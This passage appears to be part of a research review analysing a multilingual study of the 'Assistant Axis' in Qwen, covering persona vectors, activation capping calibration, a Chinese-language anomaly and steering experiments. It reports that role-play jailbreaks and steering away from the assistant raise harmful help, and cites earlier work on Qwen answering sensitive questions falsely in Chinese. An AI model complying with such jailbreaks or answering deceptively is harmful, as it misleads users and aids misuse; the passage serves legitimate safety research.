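Yoo and colleagues also tried a different method, from *Persona Vectors: Monitoring and Controlling Character Traits* (2025). Persona vectors are directions for traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. To get one for the assistant, Yoo and colleagues contrasted it with five roles from the far end of the Assistant Axis. The table shows the average cosine between each language's persona vector and three other directions:

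| Compared with | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| English persona vector | 0.918 | 0.860 | 0.713 |
| Assistant Axis in the same language | 0.771 | 0.737 | 0.596 |
| English Assistant Axis | 0.725 | 0.687 | 0.604 |

The first row shows the same trend as before, but its low-resource average is 0.713, well above the 0.577 for the Assistant Axis. The size of the gap therefore depends on the method.

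The other two rows count against the idea that low-resource languages have assistant personas of their own. If they do, two methods applied to the same language should both find the local persona, so their directions should be closer to each other than to an English direction. In high-resource languages they are, by a small margin. But the low-resource persona vectors were no closer to the Assistant Axis in their own language than to the English one. Much of the difference between a low-resource axis and the English one may therefore be specific to the roles or the method.

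There is also evidence that the axes share some content. Yoo and colleagues used the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to say later. The top word for the assistant end was "recommendations" or "policies" in 26 languages. Chinese words for "eternal" and "forever" were near the other end. They also looked for sparse autoencoder features that point along the axis. A feature for explanatory or encyclopedic phrasing was among the ten closest to the assistant end in 28 of the 31 languages, and one for poetic language was among the ten closest to the role-playing end in 24.

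This suggests that genre may be a confound, and translation preserves it. A model answering as itself tends to write like a reference book, while a model playing a ghost or a shaman tends to write more like a novelist, so the axis may represent genre as well as persona. One could test this by comparing the projection of the default assistant writing in a literary style with that of a fully role-played biologist writing in an expository style.

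### A less assistant-like default, or a language offset

Yoo and colleagues also measured how far each language's default answers lie along the English axis. Languages with fewer resources had lower projections (a rank correlation of 0.831). In all 30 languages other than English, the projection was below the threshold that Lu and colleagues use for capping, so a cap calibrated in English would alter even ordinary answers in these languages. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the default state in low-resource languages is closer to role-playing, which might explain why jailbreaks work better there.

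Only English is above the threshold, but a small downward shift is enough to put another language below it. This is because the threshold, as Lu and colleagues note, is roughly the average projection of default answers in English.

The projection also contains the language effect. A default answer in Swahili differs from one in English because it is in Swahili, and nothing guarantees that this difference is perpendicular to the English axis. Suppose the cap is at 9, and consider two ways in which the Swahili default could end up at 4:

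| Projection on the English axis | Default | Role-playing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Swahili, with only a language offset | 4 | −6 | 10 |
| Swahili, with a less assistant-like default | 4 | 0 | 4 |

In the second row, the Swahili assistant is just as distinct from other roles as the English one, but all the Swahili projections are lower. In the third row, the default really is closer to role-playing. You can't distinguish these cases from the default projections alone.

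Subtracting one Swahili average from another cancels the effect of the language, so the gap between them doesn't include it. In each language, the gap equals the length of the language's own axis multiplied by that axis's cosine with the English axis. For Chinese, this is 28.25 × 0.621, or about 17.5, compared with 23.17 for English. Both the length and the cosine generally fall with resource level, so the gap must generally be smaller in low-resource languages too. A language offset therefore probably doesn't explain all of the drop in projections, but it could still account for much of it.

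Activation length may also contribute. Qwen's activations are generally longer in high-resource languages, which increases their projection on any direction they partly align with. Yoo and colleagues showed that this explains only part of the trend in the length of the axis, but they don't report a similar correction for the default projections.

The paper's other tests of the default state don't establish whether the assistant persona itself differs across languages. One found that the average default activation is more similar to the English one in higher-resource languages, with a rank correlation of 0.865. Cutting every answer to its first 96 tokens made little difference (0.870), although 96 tokens cover less content in Tamil than in English. Both tests use raw averages without removing the effect of language, so the same trend could appear even if the persona were identical in every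 language, as long as the language vectors of low-resource languages differ more from the English one.

Another test avoids the offset by comparing answers within each language. Yoo and colleagues measured how far fully harmful answers to a jailbreak lay from the default answers along the English axis, and divided this distance by the typical length of an activation. The result was 0.080 in two high-resource languages, 0.072 in three medium-resource ones and 0.057 in three low-resource ones. Harmful answers were closer to the default in low-resource languages, as the role-playing explanation predicts, but the 95% confidence intervals for the high-resource and low-resource distances overlap slightly. The English axis is also poorly suited to Swahili, because a change of persona along the Swahili axis would measure only about 38% as long along the English one. Measuring the distance along each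 language's own axis would be a better test.

*Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* removes the offset between languages by subtracting each language's mean before comparing concepts. Here, subtracting each language's average over both default and role-played answers would leave only the persona difference.

In *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing*, Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues (2026) show how an offset can affect probes. They trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether it would solve a mathematics problem, using 3,000 problems in ten languages. Probes trained in English still ranked problems fairly well in other languages, but their probabilities no longer matched the actual success rates. Training on all ten languages, with the same total number of examples, reduced this mismatch by 38% to 69%. The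 shift in Aziz and colleagues' harmfulness scores was a similar problem.

The English cap probably needs recalibrating too, by an amount that depends on the cause. If Swahili only has an offset, the threshold should move down with it, because raising ordinary Swahili answers to the English level would push them away from their normal state for no benefit. If the model really is less assistant-like in Swahili, lowering the threshold would remove some of the protection capping is meant to provide.

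### The Chinese exception

Chinese has one of the largest shares of web pages, but its axis had a cosine of 0.621 with the English one, the lowest of any high-resource language. Its cosine with the other 29 non-English axes averaged 0.509, while those 29 averaged 0.785 with each other. The Chinese axis was also the longest of the 31.

By the paper's figures, the axes of the 29 other languages are slightly less similar to the English axis (about 0.75 on average) than to each other. Comparing every axis with the English one therefore makes them look somewhat less alike than they are. An average over many languages might be a better reference, as it was for figurative language. However, the axes of low-resource languages may also resemble each other because the model handles all of those languages poorly.

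Yoo and colleagues suggest that rule-following is part of the Chinese persona. Alibaba, a Chinese company, develops Qwen, and earlier work found that, in Chinese, Qwen models refuse politically sensitive questions or answer them falsely. The Jacobian lens offers slight support, since "adherence" is among the words at the assistant end of the Chinese axis. But that end also includes sexual vocabulary in other languages, so "adherence" alone is weak evidence. If Qwen's training is responsible, Chinese should not stand out in the same way in Gemma or Llama.

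The Chinese default answers also lie closer to the English assistant end than those of any other non-English language, even though the Chinese axis points in a rather different direction. The position of the default answers and the direction of the axis can apparently vary separately. Chinese activations have the largest norms of any language in the study, which may partly explain this result.

### Steering with the English axis

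To test whether these differences affect behaviour, Yoo and colleagues gave Qwen a role-play jailbreak with 315 harmful requests in each of nine languages. They steered it with either the language's own axis or the English one. Without steering, the model gave clear and useful help with 51.1% of the requests. Steering towards the assistant end reduced this to as little as 22.9%, and steering away raised it to 57.7%.

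When steering away from the assistant, the language's own axis increased harmful help by 2.1 percentage points more than the English axis did. This difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 2.3 × 10⁻⁵), but it is small compared with the 28-point drop from steering towards the assistant. In that direction, the language's own axis did better at every strength, but the difference was significant at only one, where it was 1.8 points. So the English axis produces most of the steering effect in other languages, despite the lower cosines. A breakdown by language would be more informative than these averages, because the choice of axis should matter most in Swahili.

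Cosine similarity seems to exaggerate practical differences in other experiments as well. Braun's vectors from different types of prompt steered about equally well. In *PRISM*, steering Qwen with a direction from another language changed its behaviour by 64 percentage points on average, compared with 59 with one from the same language. In Llama, however, directions from another language had only about half the effect of those from the same language.

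Transfer may also work better in one direction than the other. According to Yoo and colleagues, Kim and Kang (2026) found that persona vectors for evil transfer more effectively from high-resource to low-resource languages. Ivanova's refusal directions showed a similar asymmetry between English and Bashkir. In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) found that personality changes learned from English dialogues carry over to a Korean model, but their method changed the model's weights instead of its activations. Yoo and colleagues tested transfer of the Assistant Axis in only one direction. Steering English answers with the Swahili axis would test the other.
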